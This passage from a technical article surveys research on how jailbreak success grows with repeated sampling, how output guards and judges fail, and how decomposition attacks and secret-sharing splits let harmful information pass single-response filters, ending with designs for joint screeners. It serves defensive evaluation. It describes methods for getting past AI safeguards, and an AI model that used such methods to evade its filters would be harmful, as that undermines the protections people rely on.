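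The risky questions are still a concern despite the lower average. In the same model, once one harmful response to a question has passed, the chance that the next one will also be harmful and pass is (α + 1) / (α + β + 1). This is 10%, or ten times the average.

### Predicting a large attack from a small test

Testing every question 1,000 times takes a lot of computation. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the beta-binomial model to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts (ASR@1000) from 100 attempts per question. They count the successes on each question, then find the α and β that make those counts most probable. When the number of attempts k is large, the share of questions still unbroken is roughly a constant divided by k^α, so they estimate that share by multiplying the share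 unbroken after n attempts by (n/k)^α.

In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, 78.3% of questions are unbroken after 100 attempts. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 multiplies this share by (1/10)^0.1, or 0.794, leaving 62.2%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 37.8%, close to the exact 37.3%. A larger α makes the unbroken share fall faster, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

The comparison method put each question's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^k and averaged the results. This avoids the overestimate that comes from using one average p, but it underestimates the risk. A question with no successes in 100 attempts gets a p of zero, so its calculated risk stays at zero however large k is, even though its true p might be 0.3%.

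Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful questions, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. The separate-rate method was off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and the beta-binomial method by 1.66. In one combination, the true ASR@1000 was 75.2%; the separate-rate method predicted 63.4% and the beta-binomial method 74.3%. The beta-binomial method's worst prediction was 82.5%, when the true value was 88.6%. It can also work with little data. In one case, it used ten attempts per question to predict an ASR@50 of 93.05%, and the measured value was 93.3%. Using 40 questions instead of 159 raised the average error to 2.9 points.

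They also found that an attack that is weaker than another on the first attempt can be stronger after many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a prompt worked less often at first than prompts from a specially trained model. The random changes had pulled ahead by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of questions, compared with 75% for the trained model's prompts. A team that tests only one attempt per question could therefore choose a defence against the wrong attack.

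The fitted α and β apply only to the questions, attack, model and judge used to fit them. A beta distribution also gives every question some chance of failing, so it implies that enough attempts will break all of them. If a filter catches every harmful response to some questions, predictions for very large k will be too high. A small test can't distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in a million.

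A team that has stored more responses than the k it wants to estimate does not need such a model. Zhang and colleagues use an exact count. If s of M stored responses to a question are harmful, the chance that a random k of them include at least one harmful response is 1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k), where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from M. With two harmful responses among 100, a random ten include at least one 19% of the time. Averaging this chance over the questions gives ASR@k, which matches the average any-response risk if each attempt is a released response to the same question.

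### How the curves look with a filter in place

Luo and Han also measured how much protection output guards retain when the attacker can try repeatedly. They tested four guard models (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, YuFeng-XGuard and GuardReasoner), alone and in combinations that block a response if any guard flags it. The table covers two attacks on Vicuna. In the first, the attacker sends one fixed jailbreak prompt 15 times, so the responses form a response set in the strict sense. The second, SequentialBreak, embeds the harmful request in a series of other requests. It has three versions. Each run tries all three, and the full budget is 12 runs. The "formula" columns show 1 − (1 − p)^k, with the average for one run as p. All figures are percentages of 100 harmful goals.

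| Output guard | Fixed prompt, 1 attempt | Formula for 15 | Measured at 15 | SequentialBreak, 3 attempts | Formula for 36 | Measured at 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 100 | 100 | 51.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.5 | 20 | 6 | 35.3 | 99 | 97 |
| WildGuard | 6.2 | 62 | 24 | 15.5 | 87 | 65 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 35.7 | 100 | 46 | 51.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GuardReasoner | 2.9 | 35 | 12 | 34.5 | 99 | 90 |
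| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 0.7 | 10 | 4 | 13.8 | 83 | 56 |
| All four | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 13.5 | 82 | 53 |

Every guard lets more through over the full budget of attempts than in a single run. YuFeng-XGuard gives hardly any protection against SequentialBreak even in a single run. Llama Guard 3 shows how testing only once can understate the risk. It stops roughly a third of successful SequentialBreak runs, but over 36 attempts the attacker succeeds on 97 of 100 goals.

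With the fixed prompt, the measured risk is far below the formula's prediction. YuFeng-XGuard let the attack succeed 35.7% of the time, but all the successes were on just 46 goals, so it must have failed on those goals more than three quarters of the time.

The guards also tend to miss the same responses. If the four guards missed SequentialBreak independently, combining them should have cut the attack's success rate per run to roughly 7%. The measured rate was 13.5%, barely lower than with just Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard together. Filters that tend to miss the same responses provide less protection together than one would expect from their separate miss rates.

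Checking the prompt as well helped much more. SequentialBreak achieved 5 of 100 goals over the full budget against a defence that screened the prompt, added a safety reminder to it and then applied three output guards. Versions of this defence also did well on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But the attacks weren't designed to beat these defences, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

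### Thousands of attempts, and prompts that change

The largest budgets come from a test of a defence inside the model. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that refusal in current models often depends on one internal signal, which a jailbreak can suppress. Their training method repeatedly finds the signals that produce refusals, switches them off, and trains the model to refuse without them, so that the model ends up with several separate ways to refuse.

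They then attacked the models with up to 7,200 randomly altered copies of each harmful prompt. The ordinary Llama 2 7B gave a harmful response to 98% of the prompts, compared with 14% after the new training. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 82% to 12%. After only 1,200 attempts per prompt, the trained models' rates were lower, at 8.4% and 7.5%. With four existing training methods, the rates after 7,200 attempts were between 20% and 58% on Llama 2 and between 8% and 48% on Gemma 2, where two of the four did better than the new method.

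The undefended Llama 2 had answered only 1% of harmful prompts when Coalson and Hong asked once, without an attack. The rise from 1% to 98% cannot be attributed to repetition alone, because every attempt also changed the prompt. Many other tests in this area also vary the prompt between attempts. Feng and colleagues drew a new prompt for each attempt, and SequentialBreak rotates through three. These tests measure what a persistent attacker can achieve, and they resemble a response set only loosely.

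Whether the prompt stays fixed or varies matters most when a filter checks the prompt. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt blocks either every response to it or none, so repeating a blocked prompt doesn't help an attacker, but each changed prompt gets a new verdict. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, with a classifier screening requests, attacks succeeded on 13 of 100 goals when the prompt stayed fixed and 57 when it varied. A curve measured with varied prompts may therefore overstate the risk from several responses to one prompt, though it fairly represents what a user with a script can do.

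### False alarms grow too

The same arithmetic applies to honest users. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, and the system blocks the whole set when any response is flagged, it will block 1 − 0.995^8, or 3.9%, of harmless sets of eight. Bringing that back to 0.5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% per response, and raising the filter's threshold to reach that rate would let more harmful responses through. If the system removes only the flagged responses, 3.9% of users still lose at least one, but almost none lose all eight.

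These figures again depend on independence, but false alarms also tend to fall on the same prompts. When Luo and Han tested their combined defences on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the combinations with both prompt checks and output guards rejected between 7.2% and 8.0%. The rejected prompts included questions about fictional characters' credit card details. Such a question is likely to trigger the filter on most of its responses, and a prompt check would block all of them at once.

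When false alarms cluster on particular questions, the system blocks fewer sets than the formula suggests. If 0.5% of questions always cause a false alarm and the rest never do, the system blocks only 0.5% of sets, whatever their size. But users who ask those questions are blocked every time, even if they regenerate the responses.

### Mistakes by the judge

Researchers usually have a program or a model judge the responses, because reading hundreds of thousands of them is impractical. The judge's false positives accumulate just as a filter's misses do. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks. With 50 responses per goal and independent errors, it would report success on 39.5% of goals even if the tested model never produced a harmful response.

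Their experiment shows how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, without any disguise, and collected 100 responses to each. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. Four ways of judging gave very different results:

| Method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
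| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B, scoring against written criteria | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The refusal-phrase check counts any response without phrases such as an apology as a success, and some of the responses it accepted were incoherent. The manual figure is also uncertain, because it comes from one reviewer who used their own definition of success. Still, the manual review largely agreed with Qwen3 on the cases that Qwen3 marked as successful. In the earlier test with one response per request, none of the three automated methods found any successes. Some of the increase to 50% is therefore probably real. This is one of the few results that come from repeating an unchanged question.

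False positives distort the results most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and a judge recognises 90% of those but also mislabels 1% of the harmless ones. It will mark 1.89% of responses as harmful, and more than half of these will be mistakes. As a defence improves, false positives therefore make up a larger share of its reported failures. The judge that Luo and Han used agreed with human labels on 90% of a sample of outputs from defended models. This was the best of the four judges they compared, but their figures for 36 attempts could still contain a good deal of error.

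The definition of success also changes the result. Zhang and colleagues graded responses for severity, and one attack's successes fell from 67 of 100 goals to 24 when they counted only responses with specific, usable details. The lower figure is more relevant to a service that wants to prevent practical help with serious crimes.

### Attempts that are really the same attempt

A judge's false positives make the risk look too high. Repeated copies of one response make it look too low, because 100 identical responses give the attacker only one chance. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own work. One of their attacks used a fixed prompt, and they had set the model's temperature to 0 with a fixed random seed, so the responses differed only through small irregularities in how the computer processed them in batches. Reading the responses did not reveal the problem, because each one was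 genuine model output.

They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment. They also recommend checking for repeated responses by counting the distinct responses to each goal, taking the median over the goals, and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that nearly all the responses differ, and theirs was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests.

A sound test can still produce a low result, because a filter that blocks most attempts may return the same refusal each time. A high result can also mislead, because the check counts two refusals with slightly different wording as distinct, even though the second gives the attacker no new information. The check detects only exact repetition, which is the easiest mistake to find.

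### Counting only consistent success

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) think the usual measure overstates the success of attacks. They propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if all k evaluations of it return a verdict of harmful. A jailbreak that works once in ten attempts would then count as a failure, whereas ASR@10 would count it as a success.

Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack, it fell from 96% to 80%. The success rate didn't fall when the judge ran at temperature 0, which made it give the same verdict every time. The drop therefore came from randomness in the judge, which labelled borderline responses inconsistently. With ten evaluations, one attack's success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. These figures are rough because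 the test set was small, with ten prompts in at least part of the work.

Judging one response several times is a sensible way to detect an unreliable judge, but requiring every verdict to agree is strict. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Repetition also cannot correct a judge that makes the same mistake on every run at temperature 0.

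Requiring several different responses to be harmful measures how consistently an attack works, rather than whether it works at least once. If each response has an independent 10% chance of being harmful and passing, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, while the chance that at least one does is 65%. The 65% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. Consistency matters more when each attempt is risky for the attacker, for instance if a service suspends accounts after a few flagged requests, because a jailbreak that works nearly every time may succeed before the service reacts.

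## How can responses that each look harmless be harmful together?

Even a perfect filter that checks one response at a time can't prevent the harm responses do in combination, because each one may reveal only a small part of what the attacker wants, or nothing at all.

### A code revealed one digit at a time

Suppose a system must not reveal a four-digit code, 7294. An attacker finds a prompt that makes each response reveal one randomly chosen digit and its position. A filter that searches each response for the whole code blocks nothing, because no response contains it.

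The first response always gives the attacker a new digit. After that, three of the four positions are unknown, so each response has a 3/4 chance of revealing a new one. An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the second digit takes 4/3 responses. The third takes 4/2 and the last takes 4/1, for a total of

1 + 4/3 + 4/2 + 4/1 ≈ 8.3 responses.

The chance of having all four digits is 9% after four responses, 78% after ten and 99% after twenty. An attacker who can test guesses may stop sooner, because each new digit cuts the number of possible codes by a factor of ten. Getting three digits takes 4.3 responses on average and leaves only ten codes to try.

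A stricter single-response filter could prevent this by blocking any response that gives even one digit with its position. Each response here leaks something, and the original filter failed because it defined harm too narrowly.

### Two numbers that reveal nothing separately

*Secret sharing*, a technique from cryptography, splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing about it on their own. To split the code 7294 in two, the first piece can be a random four-digit number, such as 3815. Subtracting it from the code digit by digit, and adding 10 whenever the result is negative, gives the second piece, 4489. Adding the two pieces digit by digit without carrying recovers the code: 3 + 4 = 7, 8 + 4 = 12 (keeping the 2), 1 + 8 = 9, and 5 + 9 = 14 (keeping the 4).

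Neither 3815 nor 4489 reveals anything about the code on its own. 3815 was random. For each of the 10,000 possible codes, exactly one starting number would have produced 4489, and all starting numbers were equally likely. A filter that checks only 4489 therefore can't distinguish it from any other random number, however strict the filter is.

A model probably couldn't produce such a pair in a list of candidates, because it writes each candidate without access to the others. If each run picked its own random number, the pieces would come from different splits and their sum would be meaningless. Both runs have to use the same number, so it must come from something both can read. If it comes from the attacker's prompt, the attacker already knows it and can work out the code from the response 4489 alone. That response is the code in a simple cipher, and a filter that reads it together with the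 prompt has the information needed to decode it.

The same argument works for any secret s and prompt x. If two responses are independent once s and x are fixed, then

P(r₁, r₂ | s, x) = P(r₁ | s, x) × P(r₂ | s, x).

If each response alone gives an attacker who knows x no information about s, then each factor on the right is the same for every possible s. So is their product, which means the pair gives no information about s either. Perfect secret sharing is therefore impossible between independent responses to one known prompt.

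Responses that each look harmless can be harmful together if both runs can read something that the attacker can't, such as a second secret in the model's standing instructions. This can also happen when the responses aren't independent, for instance when one output contains two answers or when agents share a memory. A provider that runs the whole system could give a screener the material that links the responses, although the screener might not recognise a disguised instruction.

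Small leaks can add up across responses, even when the responses are independent. Suppose one of two patients has an illness, and each response names the right patient 60% of the time. One response is weak evidence, but the majority answer from 101 independent responses is right about 98% of the time.

### Splitting a harmful question into harmless ones

Most research on combined harm concerns attackers who ask several different questions. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, called this method *mosaic prompts*. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions can be harmless on its own, so an attacker can request them separately, and a filter that checks each request alone can't detect the combination. Even a system that permits only two outputs could leak any hidden text one bit at a time, if an attacker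 can make the model choose between the outputs according to that text.

Later work usually calls this a decomposition attack. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because every request is acceptable by itself.

In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish a *security adversary*, who succeeds by making the model produce a forbidden output, from an *inferential adversary*, who succeeds by learning something forbidden, whatever the individual outputs look like. Single-response filters are designed to stop security adversaries.

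To measure learning, the researchers used a small language model as the attacker and had it take a multiple-choice test before and after questioning a larger model. Its belief in the correct answer, a*, is the probability it gives to that option. If q is the test question and h is the attacker's notes from the larger model's responses, the *impermissible information leakage* is

IIL = p(a* | h, q) × log [p(a* | h, q) / p(a* | q)].

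The logarithm measures the proportional growth in the attacker's belief, and the factor in front lowers the score if the attacker is still unsure. Increases from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% both multiply the belief by nine, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second only 0.02.

This measure gives too little weight to cases where the attacker is misled. If the attacker's belief in the right answer falls from 50% to 1%, the score is only −0.04, whereas a rise from 50% to 99% scores 0.68. An attack that did each of these on half the questions would have a clearly positive average score, even though the attacker's average belief in the right answers stayed at 50%.

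### What the experiments found

The questions came from WMDP, a test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers kept 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions that Llama Guard 3 or another guard model, ShieldGemma, had flagged as unsafe. For each question, the attacking model could ask six sub-questions in two rounds of three. It took the relevant part of each response and then answered the original question. Filters checked the sub-questions and the responses, and the attacking model received nothing when a filter flagged either.

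Three small models attacked four larger ones. Decomposition extracted more information on average than PAIR, a jailbreak method in which the attacking model repeatedly rewrites a prompt. One of the larger models had undergone *unlearning*, extra training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Decomposition remained effective against it, even though unlearning had cut its WMDP score from 66% to 37.5%.

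*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), the paper's first version, reports figures from a smaller test with Llama Guard 3 as the only filter. "Flags" is the average number of times the filter flagged an interaction during one attack, and an attack usually had six interactions.

| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage, decomposition | Leakage, PAIR | Flags, decomposition | Flags, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
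| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

With natural logarithms, a leakage of 0.95 is equivalent to going from a guess among four options (25%) to 81% confidence, and 0.43 to reaching 55%. Decomposition did better in every row, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.317).

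In one successful attack, the small model generated ordinary biology questions about what each of three bacterial genes does. The answers raised the probability it assigned to the correct option from 10% to 98.5%. The jailbreak presented the task as research to make the bacterium less dangerous, and raised that probability only to 80% on the same multiple-choice question.

Responses that each look harmless can be harmful together only if the task can be split and the attacker knows how to split it. Decomposition often failed because the attacking model wrote poor sub-questions. Some asked about a computer program without including it, so the larger model couldn't answer. Others repeated the original question. One of these asked for the dangerous concentration of a poison, a single fact that probably can't be split into useful parts.

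The test also made the attacker's job unrealistically easy, because the attacker only had to choose among four options, whereas someone planning real harm would have to work out a whole procedure. The experts who wrote WMDP's questions didn't consider them explicitly dangerous. The results are good evidence that forbidden information can get past filters in pieces, but weak evidence of how much practical harm follows.

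### A limit on total leakage, and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting what an attacker can learn, instead of which outputs the system may produce. Their *information censorship* requires the expected leakage over k interactions to stay below a limit, ε, for every attacker considered and every choice of k questions. Checking every combination of questions is impractical, so they start from a system that keeps each single interaction below ε. They prove that

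total expected leakage ≤ kε + D,

where D measures how much the responses depend on one another beyond what the secret itself explains.

The two examples with the code illustrate the two terms. If leakage is averaged over all the codes the attacker thought possible, each new digit leaks log 10, or 2.3. The leaks from four digits add up to the full 9.2, so D is zero. With secret sharing, each number leaks nothing on its own, so kε is zero and D accounts for the entire 9.2. D is also zero for independent responses to one known prompt, which agrees with the earlier argument that such responses can't share a secret perfectly.

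This addition doesn't work for the score used in the experiments, which depends only on the true answer. Knowing one digit of the code scores 0.002, two digits 0.05, three 0.69 and all four 9.2. A filter that used this score to limit each response separately would treat the first digits revealed as almost harmless.

The researchers suggest a randomised mechanism to meet the limit. It returns the model's response with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty string. The probability t is ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single interaction, capped at 1. If that largest leakage is 2 and ε is 0.1, t is 5%.

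If empty responses have no value to honest users, the service keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness, here 5%, wherever it applies the mechanism. To keep the total for ten independent interactions below 0.1, it would have to lower ε to 0.01 and return only one response in 200.

Even then, the limit applies to an average. When the mechanism returns a response, it returns it in full, so a response that contains the secret still reveals it 5% of the time. An attacker who repeats the question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one response. Setting t also requires knowing the worst possible leakage, which would be very hard to calculate for open-ended text.

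A second theorem covers any mechanism that meets the limit. An honest user can learn at most the sum of three terms from a response: ε, the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the harmful answer were known, and the information that makes an attacker more confident of permitted answers. If a doctor and a poisoner need to know the same dose, the harmful answer also answers the doctor's question, so the second term is zero and the doctor can learn little more than the poisoner is allowed to.

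### How much another response adds

Nearly all the experiments on combined harm use different sub-questions rather than several responses to one question. Glukhov and colleagues also ran every model at temperature 0, so repeating a question would return much the same text. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) turned each of 600 harmful goals into five questions, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 tasks for AI agents into an average of six subtasks each. Sub-questions are written to get missing pieces, but another response to the same question may contain nothing new.

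Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) offer a useful test of whether two responses differ in *NoveltyBench*. They count responses as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. They collected ten responses at temperature 1 to each of 1,100 prompts with many valid answers, and used a trained classifier to count the distinct ones.

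| Model | Distinct responses out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 |

The counts are approximate, since the classifier agreed with human labels on only 79% of test pairs, and newer models may behave differently. But these prompts left room for varied answers, so a question with a single right answer would probably produce even less variety. An attacker who collects ten responses from a model like GPT-4o may have only two or three useful ones to combine.

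The number of responses an attacker needs depends mostly on the rarest piece. In the code example, each digit was equally likely to appear. If one digit instead appeared in only one response in 100, the attacker would need at least 100 responses on average, however often the other three appeared.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found a lot of overlap between different models' responses too, so asking several models may add less variety than expected. For each open-ended prompt, it collected 50 responses from each of 25 models. For a typical prompt, the 50 most similar responses came from about eight different models. If each model had its own distinct answers, those 50 would all have come from one model.

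Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute some of that evidence. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and collected 750 responses. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The responses also contained 36 other comparisons, most of them rare, and many of the rare ones came from responses that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, 85% used a river, so ten drawn at random would all use it about a fifth of the time. For this question, at least, one response that lists alternatives could be more useful to an attacker than several that don't.

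They also found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8, which the earlier work had treated as a sign that two responses had converged. A screener that discarded similar responses as duplicates could therefore discard the one sentence that completes a harmful answer.

Asking for alternatives is a more reliable way to get variety. In *NoveltyBench*, diversity improved when the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. However, responses produced with the earlier answers in view are no longer independent. The model can use those answers to supply what was missing, and it could even produce the second half of a shared secret. The request for something different is at least visible to a filter that reads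 the conversation.

### When near-identical responses still leak something

Responses can also be informative together without giving different answers, as in the example of the two patients. The best direct evidence comes from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, in which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from 64 ordinary responses to it. In one example, the prompt was a multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources, and every response shown gave the answer coal, with slightly different explanations.

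The method recovered the exact wording of 21% of 1,000 test prompts to Llama 2 Chat. It scored 56.8 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. Reconstructions improved with more responses up to about 64, but using 256 raised the BLEU score only to 57.7.

In this real case, many responses to one question were each harmless but together revealed the prompt. That only matters when the person collecting the responses didn't write the prompt. This case doesn't show that repeated responses would add up to instructions for a crime. The researchers also reconstructed the hidden standing instructions of applications, but they used four different questions to do so.

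Randomness can help or hinder this kind of attack. When Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov lowered the temperature from 1.5 to 1, the BLEU score fell from 56.9 to 45.0, probably because the 64 responses became more alike. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, reconstructed prompts from a single response, using full access to the model. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 reduced their score from 35.4 to 30.1. Randomness only adds noise to a single response, but it gives an attacker with many responses more to compare, so it is a poor defence when the attacker can collect a lot of them.

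*Leak@k* (2025) criticises unlearning research for mostly checking one response per question, or averaging leakage over several responses, which can miss this kind of accumulation.

### Can a system block the combination but keep the pieces?

One objection is that no system can prevent combined harm without also blocking ordinary knowledge. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues point out that any forbidden text consists of permitted parts, down to single letters, and a model that couldn't produce letters would be useless. Larger pieces pose the same problem, because chemistry students, nurses and programmers need the facts that an attacker would combine, and they ask for them in the same words as an attacker.

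The argument from letters is weaker than it seems because, as the same paper acknowledges, letters don't help someone who doesn't already know what text to spell. To be harmful together, the pieces have to contain something the attacker lacks, and the attacker has to know how they fit together. A defence could therefore concentrate on pieces that are hard to find elsewhere.

A joint screener can also forbid a combination while permitting every part of it. For example, it could let any user learn one digit of the code but never all four. Privacy researchers face the same problem when they publish statistics. In an example from *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), someone who knows the date of your medical appointment can learn something sensitive about you by comparing a count from before that date with one from after it, even though each count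 seems harmless separately. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) warns that two releases, each judged low-risk, can together be a catastrophic violation of privacy.

The usual remedy is a *privacy budget*, a limit on the total leakage from all releases. Publishing one statistic in more detail leaves less of the budget for the others, but no statistic is forbidden in itself. A budget for model responses would be harder to apply, because there is no standard measure of how much a paragraph of advice contributes to a crime.

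Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, used 119 invented scenarios to measure how blocking harmful combinations of answers affects legitimate ones. Each of several AI agents held one table of data, such as customers' names or their purchases, and an attacker combined the agents' answers to infer something private. Other questions required combining answers for legitimate purposes, so agents that refused everything would have failed the test.

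| Defence | Sensitive queries blocked | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step | As low as 31–39% for two of three models | About 65–76% |
| Each agent also considers what the questioner may be trying to infer | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents share their records and vote, and one vote can refuse | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Agents that shared records lost much less usefulness than agents that each guessed at the questioner's intentions alone, and they gave nearly as much protection. The scenarios were much tidier than real conversations, since every private fact came from a few small tables. The attacker also had a correct plan from the start, which probably made the attacks more successful. Still, the results suggest that how much usefulness is lost by blocking combinations depends a good deal on what the defenders can see.

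The objection is strongest when an attacker spreads requests over many accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that if honest requests can't be told apart from the attacker's, stronger protection necessarily blocks more honest users. The objection is weaker for a list of candidates, because the provider knows that they all answer one question and go to one party. Withholding one candidate doesn't stop anyone else from asking about the same facts.

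How much blocking a response helps also depends on whether the information is secret or public. If a company holds the only copy of an access code, blocking the last digit protects the code. If the missing piece is in a textbook, blocking it only delays the attacker, and it delays honest readers just as much. For knowledge that some professions need but the public doesn't, *LLM Censorship* suggests borrowing access controls from computer security, so that only trusted users can receive it. That requires the provider to know who its users are, and a trusted user could still pass the pieces on.

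## How can a filter judge several responses at once?

A screener can block the piece that completes a harmful answer only if it tracks which other pieces the recipient has. Ways to do this range from adding up numerical scores to keeping a record of everything the recipient has received.

### Combining scores

The simplest rule gives each response a harm score and blocks the set when the highest score reaches a threshold, θ. This is equivalent to filtering each response separately, because the highest score reaches θ exactly when at least one response would fail by itself. An operator can raise θ for larger sets to limit false alarms, but this only changes the threshold of the single-response filter. A set of k responses needs k short checks, which can run in parallel.

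Adding the scores lets a filter use weaker evidence. In the earlier address example, the response with the customer's street scored 0.25, the one with the house number and town scored 0.30, and the refusal scored 0.02. The highest score is only 0.30, but the total is 0.57, so a sum rule with θ = 0.5 blocks the set. The same rule also blocks a set of ten harmless recipes that score 0.06 each. Raising θ to 1 lets the recipes through, but it also lets through a set in which one response scores 0.90 for giving the full address and the others score almost nothing. A filter that uses a sum rule therefore needs the highest-score rule as well. It still runs only k short checks.

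Adding only the few highest scores works better. The top two scores total 0.55 for the address and 0.12 for the recipes. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, use a rule like this to decide when to examine related conversations more closely. Their monitor discards exact duplicates first. A filter for response sets needs this step too, or four identical copies of a borderline answer would count as four pieces of evidence.

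A total score cannot show whether the responses contain different pieces of information that can be combined. Two differently worded responses that both give the street would score 0.50, nearly as much as a pair that gives the street and the house number, although the second response adds no information. Sums can flag some cases of combined harm, but a judge has to read the text to confirm them.

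### Reading the responses together

A judge that reads all k responses in one input can detect when one supplies what another lacks. The filter blocks when the judge's score for the whole input reaches a threshold. In principle, this catches both a single harmful response and combined harm. It takes only one call to the judge, but that call requires more computation as k grows. Language models compare each token with the others in the input, so reading ten equally long responses together takes about ten times as many comparisons as reading them separately. This is manageable for ten responses of 400 tokens each, but not for a user's whole history.

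One model can summarise the responses to shorten the input for a second model, which judges the summary. If the summary has a fixed maximum length and the summariser updates it after each response, the computation per response stays roughly constant. The judge can catch either kind of harm, but only if the summary keeps the details that matter, such as the house number, which would be lost if the summary were just "a story about a customer".

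Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, tested the effect of summarising conversations on two guard models. With Qwen3Guard, summarising raised both the miss rate, from 78.8% to 81.5%, and the false-alarm rate. Since the guard missed most of the harm even with the full text, the test shows little about how summaries would work with a better judge. Quoting may be safer than paraphrasing. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested a monitor in which one step extracts quotations and another scores them. It detected harm almost as well as a monitor that read everything.

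A *buffer* keeps the m responses with the highest individual scores, and a judge reads only those. This requires k short checks plus a judgement whose length stops growing once the buffer is full. A response that is harmful by itself will usually score high enough to enter the buffer. Harm that comes from combining responses is harder to catch, because every necessary piece has to score high enough to stay in the buffer. In the secret-sharing example, neither 3815 nor 4489 would stand out among other numbers.

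### Recording what the recipient has obtained

A *ledger* lists the pieces of information that the recipient already has. The system blocks a new response if the ledger and the response together contain every piece needed for some harmful task. Suppose the recipient has the first, second and fourth digits of a four-digit secret code. The system can allow a response that repeats the first digit, but it must block one that supplies the third. It leaves the ledger unchanged when it blocks a response, because the recipient has learned nothing from it.

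The system checks each response once to identify its pieces, then quickly compares them with the list, without rereading earlier responses. A ledger can catch both kinds of harm, since a response that is harmful by itself supplies all the pieces at once. However, it only works for tasks that someone has listed in advance. It's easy to list the parts of a customer's address but impossible to list every way to assemble dangerous advice, although researchers can do so for a fixed test. One ledger in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* matched each request to the nearest of 365 predefined programming functions.

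### Two properties a joint screener should have

Someone who receives several responses can read them in any order and ignore any of them. The filter's verdict should therefore not depend on their order, so G(x, r₁, r₂) should equal G(x, r₂, r₁), and likewise for larger sets. Adding a response should also never make a harmful set look safe, so if G(x, r₁, …, rₖ) = 1, then G(x, r₁, …, rₖ, rₖ₊₁) should be 1 too.

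An extra response can make a set less informative. For example, a list of all 10,000 four-digit codes contains the right one, but the recipient learns nothing from it. However, a screener that relied on wrong answers as decoys would have to be sure the recipient couldn't rule them out, so the second property is still a sensible default.

The highest score, the sum and the sum of the top few scores all have both properties if no score is negative. An average lacks the second because harmless responses lower it. For example, adding nine responses that score 0.02 to one that scores 0.90 lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.108. Adding log-odds, a standard way to combine independent evidence, has the same problem, since each harmless-looking response lowers the total.

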